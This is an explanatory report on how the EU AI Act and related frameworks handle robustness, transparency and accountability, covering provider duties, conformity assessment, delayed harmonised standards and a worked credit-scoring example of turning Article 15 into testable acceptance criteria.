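# Engineering and auditing robustness, transparency and accountability in AI systems

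## What the rules ask for and who must show compliance

Governments, standards bodies and researchers use the term "trustworthy AI" for AI systems that people have good grounds to rely on. Their lists of the properties this requires differ, but nearly all include robustness, transparency and accountability. A robust system maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by accident or because of an attack. A transparent system comes with enough information for the people who use it, check it or live with its decisions to understand what it does and why. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for the system, can show how they built and ran it, and bears the consequences when it goes wrong. An audit is a systematic judgement of whether the evidence shows that a system or organisation meets stated criteria.

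A bank might buy a model to score loan applicants. The model is robust if its scores still predict default in a recession, or after applicants learn which answers raise a score. It is transparent if a loan officer can tell what a low score means and a rejected applicant can find out why. Accountability concerns whether the bank or the vendor must answer for wrong scores.

### Where the requirements came from

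In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (April 2019) set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. A month later the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted AI principles, which they revised in 2024. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

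| | EU expert group | OECD principles | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility | Proper functioning in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions; people can override, repair or retire the system | Stable performance across varied circumstances, as part of "valid and reliable"; attacks come under "secure and resilient" |
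| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Meaningful information on capabilities and limits; affected people can understand an output and challenge it | Information about the system and its outputs for those who deal with it; explainability is a separate characteristic |
| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of negative impacts, documented trade-offs, redress | Each actor answers for the system according to its role, and keeps data, processes and decisions traceable | Shares a heading with transparency, which it presupposes; organisations assign roles and responsibilities |

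Frameworks use the same headings to cover different things. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built and how it was working at a given time. The expert group treats it as part of transparency, while the OECD put it under robustness in 2019 and moved it to accountability in 2024. Anyone comparing two frameworks therefore has to compare what each heading covers. Human oversight, the subject of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, is a large topic of its own, so the discussion below covers it only where robustness, transparency or accountability depends on it.

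None of these texts is legally binding. Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, observes that regulators around the world mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules. Those rules are in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its recital 27 recalls the expert group's seven requirements, but the Act does not treat them equally. Robustness and transparency each have an article, accountability has no article of its own, and environmental sustainability is largely left to voluntary codes of conduct.

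### Whom the AI Act binds

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the articles' amended wording.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the loan example, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

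The requirements a provider must meet depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions the provider has in mind for it. Under Article 3(12), regulators determine that purpose from the instructions for use, the technical documentation and sales material. A provider that claims more in a brochure than in the manual may therefore have more to prove.

The heavy duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by EU product-safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit scoring), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A provider can claim an exemption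 by arguing that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but must then document that assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people, such as credit-scoring models, cannot be exempted.

Under Article 25, a deployer, importer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. A company that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants therefore takes on all the provider duties. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Model developers can easily avoid these obligations by ruling out such use, and the downstream company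 may then have to prove the robustness of a system it cannot inspect.

### What the provider has to do

Under Article 8, compliance takes account of a system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for the whole life of the product. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must add any risks that come to light after sale, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the AI system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider that tests first and then picks a threshold the system passes has not met Article 9(8), because the threshold must be defined before testing.

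Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before release, keep it up to date, and make it complete enough for an authority to assess compliance from it. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, including design choices and their rationale, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after release.

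Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically in logs throughout their lifetime, so that people can detect risks and monitor operation. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Article 13, the Act's main transparency rule for high-risk systems, requires a system to be clear enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with any known circumstances that could affect those levels. People affected by the system's decisions get less from the provider. They are protected mainly by the deployer's duty under Article 26(11) to tell them that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, and by a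 separate right to an explanation under Article 86.

Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in five paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of all three, and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle.
- Paragraph 2 gives the Commission the task of encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods.
- Paragraph 3 obliges the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.
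- Paragraph 4 is the robustness rule proper. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, in themselves or in their environment. Backups and fail-safe plans are possible means. Systems that go on learning after release also need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs.
- Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attackers. It names poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

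Article 13 requires providers to disclose robustness results as well as accuracy, which is easy to miss because paragraph 3 of Article 15 mentions only accuracy. The two articles therefore need to be read together, and summaries are a poor substitute for either. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page uses "should be resilient" to errors where the regulation uses "shall", and the Commission notes that its summaries have no legal force.

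Article 17 requires the provider to maintain a quality management system with written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping. The last subject, covered in one line, is an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff. This is the closest these requirements come to a clause on accountability. Providers that are financial institutions can satisfy most of Article 17 by following the governance rules of EU financial law.

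An auditor checking for accountability will find no single requirement in the Act to test against, and has to assemble one from several provisions. Before release, the provider issues a declaration of conformity on its "sole responsibility", and a named person signs it. Logs and retained documents make it possible to reconstruct events, and Article 21 lets an authority demand both. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents.

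### Two routes to showing compliance

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. It takes one of two forms.

In the first, internal control under Annex VI, the provider assesses itself with no outside party involved. It verifies that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match that documentation. This route applies to every Annex III area except biometrics, so a vendor of credit-scoring, hiring or exam-grading software certifies its own product.

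Under the other route, set out in Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated. It can obtain full access to the training and test data where relevant, require more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have failed. After issuing a certificate, it carries out periodic audits.

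Providers of biometric systems may use either route if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the European technical standards that support the Act, or common specifications that the Commission issues in their place. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. The standards are late, so the choice is largely theoretical for now. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, with the Act's requirements added.

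For most high-risk uses, the first outsider to see the evidence may be an official who asks for it after something has gone wrong. A provider that assesses its own compliance therefore has good reason to keep a file that a sceptical outsider could follow.

### Fines and dates

Article 99 caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of provider and deployer duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or incomplete information. A robustness failure can lead to a fine through Article 16, which is on the list of punishable breaches and whose first point requires providers to comply with Articles 9 to 15. Those articles are not on the list themselves.

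Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures instead. A provider with €2 billion in turnover can be fined up to €60 million for breaching its duties, while one with €4 million can be fined up to €120,000.

Accounts of the 2026 amendment give different adoption dates because the process had several steps. According to the Official Journal text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The act is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

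The amendment postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators said they did this because standards, guidance and the setting up of national authorities were delayed. They also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission is to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

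The exemption for systems already on the market may matter more than the postponement. Systems sold before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to exempt all later units of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting Article 15, provided it does not significantly change the design. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

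### Binding rules elsewhere

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening and hiring, must manage risks, explain results as far as technically feasible, provide for human supervision and keep records. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far below the EU's.

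New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is much narrower. Employers may use automated hiring and promotion tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year, and employers must publish a summary of the results. The law has no robustness requirement, but unlike the EU, it requires an outside auditor for this kind of software.

### Specifying, building, testing and auditing

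Under all of these laws, someone has to do four different jobs, which are easy to confuse. Specifying means stating what the system must do, under which conditions and to what measured level. For the loan model, a specification might be that its error rate will rise by no more than two percentage points if unemployment goes from 5% to 8%. Building means making choices that give the system a chance of meeting that level, such as including records from past recessions in the training data. Testing means measuring the result, here by running the finished model on recession-era records it has not seen and comparing the error rates.

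Auditing starts from the evidence produced by the other work. The auditor asks whether two points was a defensible limit for a bank's lending decisions, whether the test records resembled the bank's own customers, and whether the model tested was the version now in use. A system can pass every test and still fail an audit because the specification was too lax or because nobody kept the records. Under the EU's self-assessment route, one company does all four jobs, including judging its own evidence.

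## Why the rules leave the requirements open

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness and systems that are "as resilient as possible", but it gives no metric, test method or threshold for either. Article 13 likewise gives no way to measure whether a deployer can interpret a system's output. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) read Article 15's call for benchmarks as an acknowledgement that benchmarks are still lacking.

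### How much of the law addresses AI-specific risks

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, counted the high-risk requirements by subject. They broke Articles 8 to 15 into single obligations, starting from the smallest numbered units, such as Article 9(5)(a), and splitting any unit that held more than one "shall", "must" or "may". This produced 111 candidate obligations.

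They then removed 24 of them, leaving 87 obligations. Four came from Article 8, which only requires providers to comply with the articles after it. Seven were "may" statements, which permit something without requiring it. Six concerned the Commission, notified bodies or the Act itself, and seven only introduced a list.

Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted these 87 obligations into those that address a risk specific to AI, those that require a process, and those that require a document. They practised on 21 of them until they agreed well enough, then labelled the full set and noted how confident they were in each label. Each obligation was given the label with the most votes, weighted by confidence.

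| Article | Obligations | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 Logging | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 Transparency | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

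The 31% figure is less reliable than it looks. On Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, the raters scored 0.69 overall but only 0.61 for the AI-specific category, and one pair scored 0.46. All four raters worked at the same institution, and none had legal expertise. A lawyer might well classify the obligations differently. For instance, every obligation in Article 9 is classed as process, although the article requires providers to find and reduce risks.

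The count also measures what an obligation is about, not how precise it is. Article 15 has the highest share of AI-specific obligations but contains no threshold. Its paragraph on attackers at least names the attacks. Schnitzer and colleagues find much less detail on accuracy and robustness, and they do not find distribution shift among the risks the articles explicitly address. Distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use differs from the data it was built on, as happens to a loan model in a recession.

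### Why the legislators wrote it this way

The Act applies one set of requirements to exam grading, credit scoring, border control and medical devices, and a metric that suits one use can be wrong for another. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that keeps harmful videos from children with a shoplifter detector. It is better for the filter to block some harmless videos than to let a harmful one through, while a shop may accept false alarms if the detector catches most thieves. Any single error limit in the Act would have been too strict for some systems and too lax for others.

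EU product law has also worked with open requirements since 1985. The European Commission explained the system in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under a policy called the New Approach, legislation contains only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies, which are private organisations, write these standards at the Commission's request. The Commission checks each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

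From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must accept that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Following a standard is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance by other means. The missing threshold in Article 15 is therefore deliberate. The difficulty is that the EU adopted the requirements before the standards existed.

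Drafting those standards is hard partly because experts dispute the concepts. The definitions of robustness that Tamponi and colleagues collect include one about errors in a model's parameters, one about variations in its input data, and one from language processing about how far someone can substitute words in a text before the model classifies it differently. A technical report on neural networks that Europe has adopted defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no real system could do. Risk is contested too, and the Commission rejected the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17 partly because its concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's.

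Measurement methods are no more developed. The same technical report gives an overview of assessment methods. Work on robustness standards has covered almost only neural networks, although many high-risk systems use simpler models. Tamponi and colleagues add that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. If a law had named a benchmark in 2024, every current system might now pass it.

Political compromise probably contributed too, though its effect is hard to isolate. The Commission's 2021 proposal required high-risk systems to be "resilient" to errors and faults. The text that Parliament and the Council agreed three years later requires them to be "as resilient as possible". The change may have been a concession to industry or a recognition that no system withstands every error. The requirement now depends on someone's judgment of how much resilience is possible.

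### The standards that were meant to fill the gap

In June 2021 two of the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. In May 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act, the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas by 30 April 2025.

The committee missed the deadline. In February 2025 about a dozen European Commission officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. Later that year the Commission replaced its 2023 request with one aligned to the final text of the Act. By the time Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the expected completion date had slipped to early 2026.

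In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the work. Normally, national standards bodies and the public comment on a draft at the enquiry stage, and a separate formal vote follows. According to a summary of the boards' announcement on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, a draft that passes its enquiry vote can now skip the formal vote and go straight to publication. The new target was the fourth quarter of 2026.

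One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has gone from draft to citation in the Official Journal. The draft entered enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. It covers how a provider organises its work, the subject of Article 17, so following it gives a provider no presumption that its product is robust or transparent.

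The rest are still in draft. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg, lists most of them. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the drafts on risk management and logging, went out for enquiry in May 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Requested area | Article | Document | Latest recorded step |
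|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | In draft |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In draft |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-4 | In draft |
| Robustness | 15 | EN 18229-5 (planned number) | Separate project since August 2026 |
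| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In draft |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In draft |

Published entries for the robustness standard conflict. The committee first planned a single framework standard covering logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, as described in *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts by the EU-funded project StandICT.eu. It later divided the framework into parts, and Part 2, prEN 18229-2, was for a time titled "Accuracy and robustness".

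That title no longer matches the content of prEN 18229-2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, still uses it, although the scope described there mentions only transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, also uses the old title in its guide to robustness. The newer entries agree with one another. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 as transparency, its companion entry lists Part 4 as accuracy, and DIN opened a separate project for Part 5, robustness, on 4 August 2026. A vendor that now claims to follow prEN 18229-2 on robustness is either using a superseded draft or relying on an outdated title. An auditor should ask for the document's date and scope, because the number alone does not identify it.

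### The case for open norms

Open wording puts the duty to find risks on whoever knows the system. The vendor of a loan model can find out that its scores fail when unemployment rises, or that applicants have learned which answers raise their scores, while a legislator drafting for every sector cannot. Article 9 therefore obliges providers to look for the risks of their own products, and Schnitzer and colleagues stress that the 40 risk sources they extracted from the Act are only a minimum. If the Act had contained a closed list, a provider could have checked only the risks on it.

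Open wording also lets the appropriate level rise as methods improve, without a new vote in Parliament, because Article 8 ties compliance to the state of the art. A fixed threshold would tend to stay where it was, and providers would aim for it even after better performance had become easy to achieve.

Standards can preserve some of this flexibility. Tamponi and colleagues note that the Commission, in its request, does not expect a standard to cover every intended purpose. Where it cannot, the standard should offer a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them, and let the provider choose based on its system's purpose.

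### The case against them

The same freedom lets two vendors of similar hiring software choose very different limits and both call them appropriate. Tamponi and colleagues warn of arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. The danger is greatest where a provider certifies its own product. The freedom also reduces legal certainty, because a careful provider cannot know in advance whether an authority will accept its reasoning.

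Enforcement is likely to be uneven. Until there are standards, national authorities have to decide for themselves what Article 15 requires, and they may decide differently. AESIA has published non-binding advice for the Spanish market, but authorities elsewhere in the EU don't have to follow it. Such differences would undercut a main purpose of having one European law, and removing them could take years of litigation.

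Passing the question to standards committees creates another problem, because much of it is not technical. An engineer can measure how many creditworthy applicants a model rejects in a recession, but deciding how many a bank may reject requires a judgement about who should bear the consequences of mistakes. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho made this point in a September 2025 letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the appropriate level of safety and fundamental rights protection.

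### Who writes the standards and who can read them

The letter opened an inquiry into a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group objected that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot see who its members are or what they discuss in meetings. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and apply balance rules like those for its own expert groups.

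The Commission answered that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence because it comes from a questionnaire run by one of the committee's own task groups, and the Commission admits that it has no official statistics and that the membership list does not show professional affiliations. A headcount also does not show who drafts the text. The code of conduct makes outside checks harder, since it restricts participants from identifying one another when they use information not in the official minutes.

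The makeup of the working groups is better evidence against the charge of total corporate control. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the group responsible for the quality management, risk management and conformity assessment standards. The European consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The Commission also argues, reasonably, that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. But it concedes that groups like ANEC and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) struggle with the length and cost of the process. EU operating grants for all standards work, of which AI is a small part, average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC.

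A court ruling has improved access to the finished texts. CEN and CENELEC hold copyright in their standards and sell them through national bodies, so a person affected by an AI system might have had to pay to read the rules it follows. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (case C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of harmonised standards. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their favour, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that an overriding public interest therefore justifies disclosing them. In a decision that October, the European Commission (2024) acknowledged that the public may request access to harmonised standards.

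The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes a reference to it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argues that disclosing these would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On this reading, anyone may now ask the Commission for EN 18286, but not for the robustness standard until it is finished and the important choices have been made. Outsiders can comment on a draft during enquiry, but they cannot see who argued for what. In a further letter in April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

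Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions, which the Commission is free to decline. The outcome does not give the public the names and minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for.

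### Whether the delay helps

The July 2026 postponement of the high-risk duties can be criticised for allowing more time without clarifying what an "appropriate level" of robustness is. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), written just after the Commission proposed the amending package, expected it to have no significant effect on JTC 21's work.

More time may not be enough to finish the standards. EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of enquiry to citation. At that pace, a robustness standard would have to enter enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027. Robustness became a separate project only in August, and DIN's entry for it shows no draft. Providers of credit-scoring or hiring software should assume they will have to justify their own robustness criteria.

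### Proposed remedies

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards but adding layers beneath them. The general standards would set principles, terms and the minimum evidence a provider must produce. Standards for each domain would list the relevant perturbations (changes in inputs or conditions that a system has to withstand), their causes, and suitable countermeasures at each stage of development. For credit scoring, the perturbations might include recessions and applicants who game the questions.

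A repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks would sit below these. The standards bodies would maintain it and update it faster than a formal standard. It would also direct providers to suitable regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the Act requires national authorities to set up. Providers could submit new methods and report how existing ones had worked.

The proposal answers the main objection to a single general standard, and the Commission's request already allows specifications for particular domains. But the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has asked for a few general requirements that are prescriptive and clear, with sector rules only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a general text can also be prescriptive and clear, and the slow progress on robustness gives their view some support.

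JTC 21's limited capacity is the larger obstacle. It has so far completed a standard for one of the ten requested areas, and layering would multiply the documents it has to write. Someone would also have to vet submissions to the repository, or vendors could recommend tests that their own products pass. The entries would be informative only, so a provider that relied on them would not gain a presumption of conformity.

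Article 41 also allows the Commission to write the missing rules itself by adopting common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The grounds for doing so include delays in producing standards and standards that deal inadequately with fundamental rights, according to the Act's relevant recital (Springlex, 2024). An institution answerable to Parliament would then make the value judgements, and anyone could read the specifications for free.

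However, under the recital, the Commission should also consider whether a delay stems from technical complexity before it intervenes. Technical complexity is plainly at least part of the reason for the delay on robustness, and Commission officials would face the same disputed definitions and immature tests as the committee. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications and said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. In the meantime, it was willing to issue guidance, which could be ready sooner but would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

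## Turning a legal clause into a testable specification

A provider that has to justify its own criteria needs a way to get from the Act's wording to something an engineer can test. The end product is a specification, and the measured level it sets is the acceptance criterion: a system that reaches it passes the test. The work takes seven steps:

1. Split the clause into single obligations.
2. Fix the system's boundary and intended purpose.
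3. List who could come to harm, and how.
4. Write a claim for each obligation.
5. Choose a metric.
6. Set an acceptance criterion.
7. Name the evidence, its owner and the events that force a re-check.

If engineers start at step 5, with a number they already have, and then look for a clause it might satisfy, they leave out anyone whose harm that number does not measure.

### An invented credit-scoring model

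The vendor, the bank and every figure in this example are fictional. The vendor sells a model that estimates the probability that a consumer loan applicant will default, defined as falling more than 90 days behind on payments within the first year. The bank uses it on 50,000 applications a year and rejects every applicant whose estimate is above 20%.

In an ordinary year, with unemployment at 5%, 3,000 of the applicants (6%) would default and 47,000 would repay. The model rejects 2,100 of those who would default and approves the other 900 (30%). It also rejects 4,700 (10%) of those who would repay.

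### From clause to claim

Under Article 15(1), a high-risk system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must each reach an "appropriate level" and stay consistent for as long as the system is in use. Schnitzer and colleagues split such clauses using an engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, which divides a requirement into a condition, a subject, a modal verb such as "shall", an action and a constraint on the action. If a list item lacks one of these parts, it takes that part from the sentence that introduces the list. Anyone who applies these rules to the same text should arrive at the same obligations.

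Under the rules, Article 15(1) is a single obligation because it contains one "shall", but a test plan needs a finer division. The article requires an appropriate level of three properties and requires each to stay consistent over time, so a provider has at least six things to show. For the credit model, one of them is that its accuracy stays consistent throughout its lifecycle, including during recessions.

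The next step is to set the boundary of the system being specified. The vendor supplies a risk estimate, but the bank may set the cut-off that turns an estimate into a rejection. If the specification omits the cut-off, the vendor can comply even when the bank rejects twice as many people as intended. Including the cut-off makes the vendor's claim depend on the bank using it, so the vendor also has to state the cut-off in the instructions for use.

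*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for safety-critical machine learning. It allows a provider to set lower requirements for a model when another component or a person can catch its errors, but it also asks the provider to account for automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. If the bank's loan officers confirm almost every rejection, their review should not count as a safeguard.

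The list of harms covers normal use and foreseeable misuse. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management includes both deliberate and accidental misuse. A creditworthy applicant the bank rejects may turn to a more expensive lender. A borrower who should not have received a loan may end up with debts they cannot repay, and the bank loses money. If the bank also uses the score to set interest rates, a use the vendor never tested, errors affect approved customers as well. The draft treats risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so each harm listed needs an estimate of both.

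The vendor can now write a robustness claim, a statement that a named system maintains a specified level of performance under specified conditions. Here the claim is that both error rates stay within set limits when unemployment rises from 5% to 8%. One obligation usually needs several claims. The same model might also have to keep working when a credit bureau changes its data format, which requires a different test.

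A claim about a whole system may need further translation before anyone can test the model inside it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must locate pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a rule that any box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the person. A model that draws no boxes would satisfy that rule, so the provider needs another requirement for missed pedestrians.

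### Choosing the metric

In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) divide the title's question into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. They argue that each choice involves a judgement about which errors and risks matter most.

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly, to mean how well a system performs the task it was designed for. The difference matters when one outcome is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin-cancer app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy in detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma".

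The credit model has the same problem. The table compares it with a more lenient model and a rule that approves everyone. It includes the F1 score, a common metric that combines precision (here the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted) and recall (the share of defaulters the model rejects).

| | Missed defaults | Wrongful rejections | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 900 | 4,700 | 88.8% | 0.43 |
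| More lenient model | 1,714 | 1,714 | 93.1% | 0.43 |
| Approve everyone | 3,000 | 0 | 94.0% | 0 |

The rule that approves everyone has the highest accuracy. The two models have the same F1 score, although one wrongly rejects nearly three times as many people and the other misses nearly twice as many defaults.

Annex IV of the Act requires providers to list their accuracy metrics, justify them and report accuracy for particular groups of people. It does not explicitly require a separate figure for each kind of error, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies, because a combined score hides the priorities behind it. The vendor therefore uses both the miss rate (the share of defaulters the model approves) and the wrongful-rejection rate (the share of creditworthy applicants it rejects).

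These are harder to measure than to define, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The vendor can check credit-bureau records to see whether those applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but this leaves out anyone whom every lender refused.

The test records also have to resemble the bank's applicants. Developers can sample so that men and women, for example, appear in the right proportions. But when they account for several traits at once, some combinations become too rare to measure well, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that discrimination against such groups can go unnoticed. Every measured rate is also an estimate, so the specification has to state whether the limit applies to the estimate itself or to the upper end of its margin of error. This choice also affects how many test records the vendor needs.

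### Setting the acceptance criterion

Test data cannot show how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, and the standards are unlikely to set a limit either. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Providers can justify a threshold by the consequences of each kind of error, by comparison with the process the system replaces, by sector norms or by agreement with the people affected, but all of these require a value judgement.

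The most explicit way to set a rejection threshold is to calculate it from the cost of each type of error. Suppose a default costs the bank €4,000 and a wrongful rejection costs it €400 in lost profit. For an applicant whose probability of default is *p*, approval has an expected cost of *p* × 4,000 and rejection an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 400. Rejection is cheaper when *p* is above 400 / (400 + 4,000), or about 9%.

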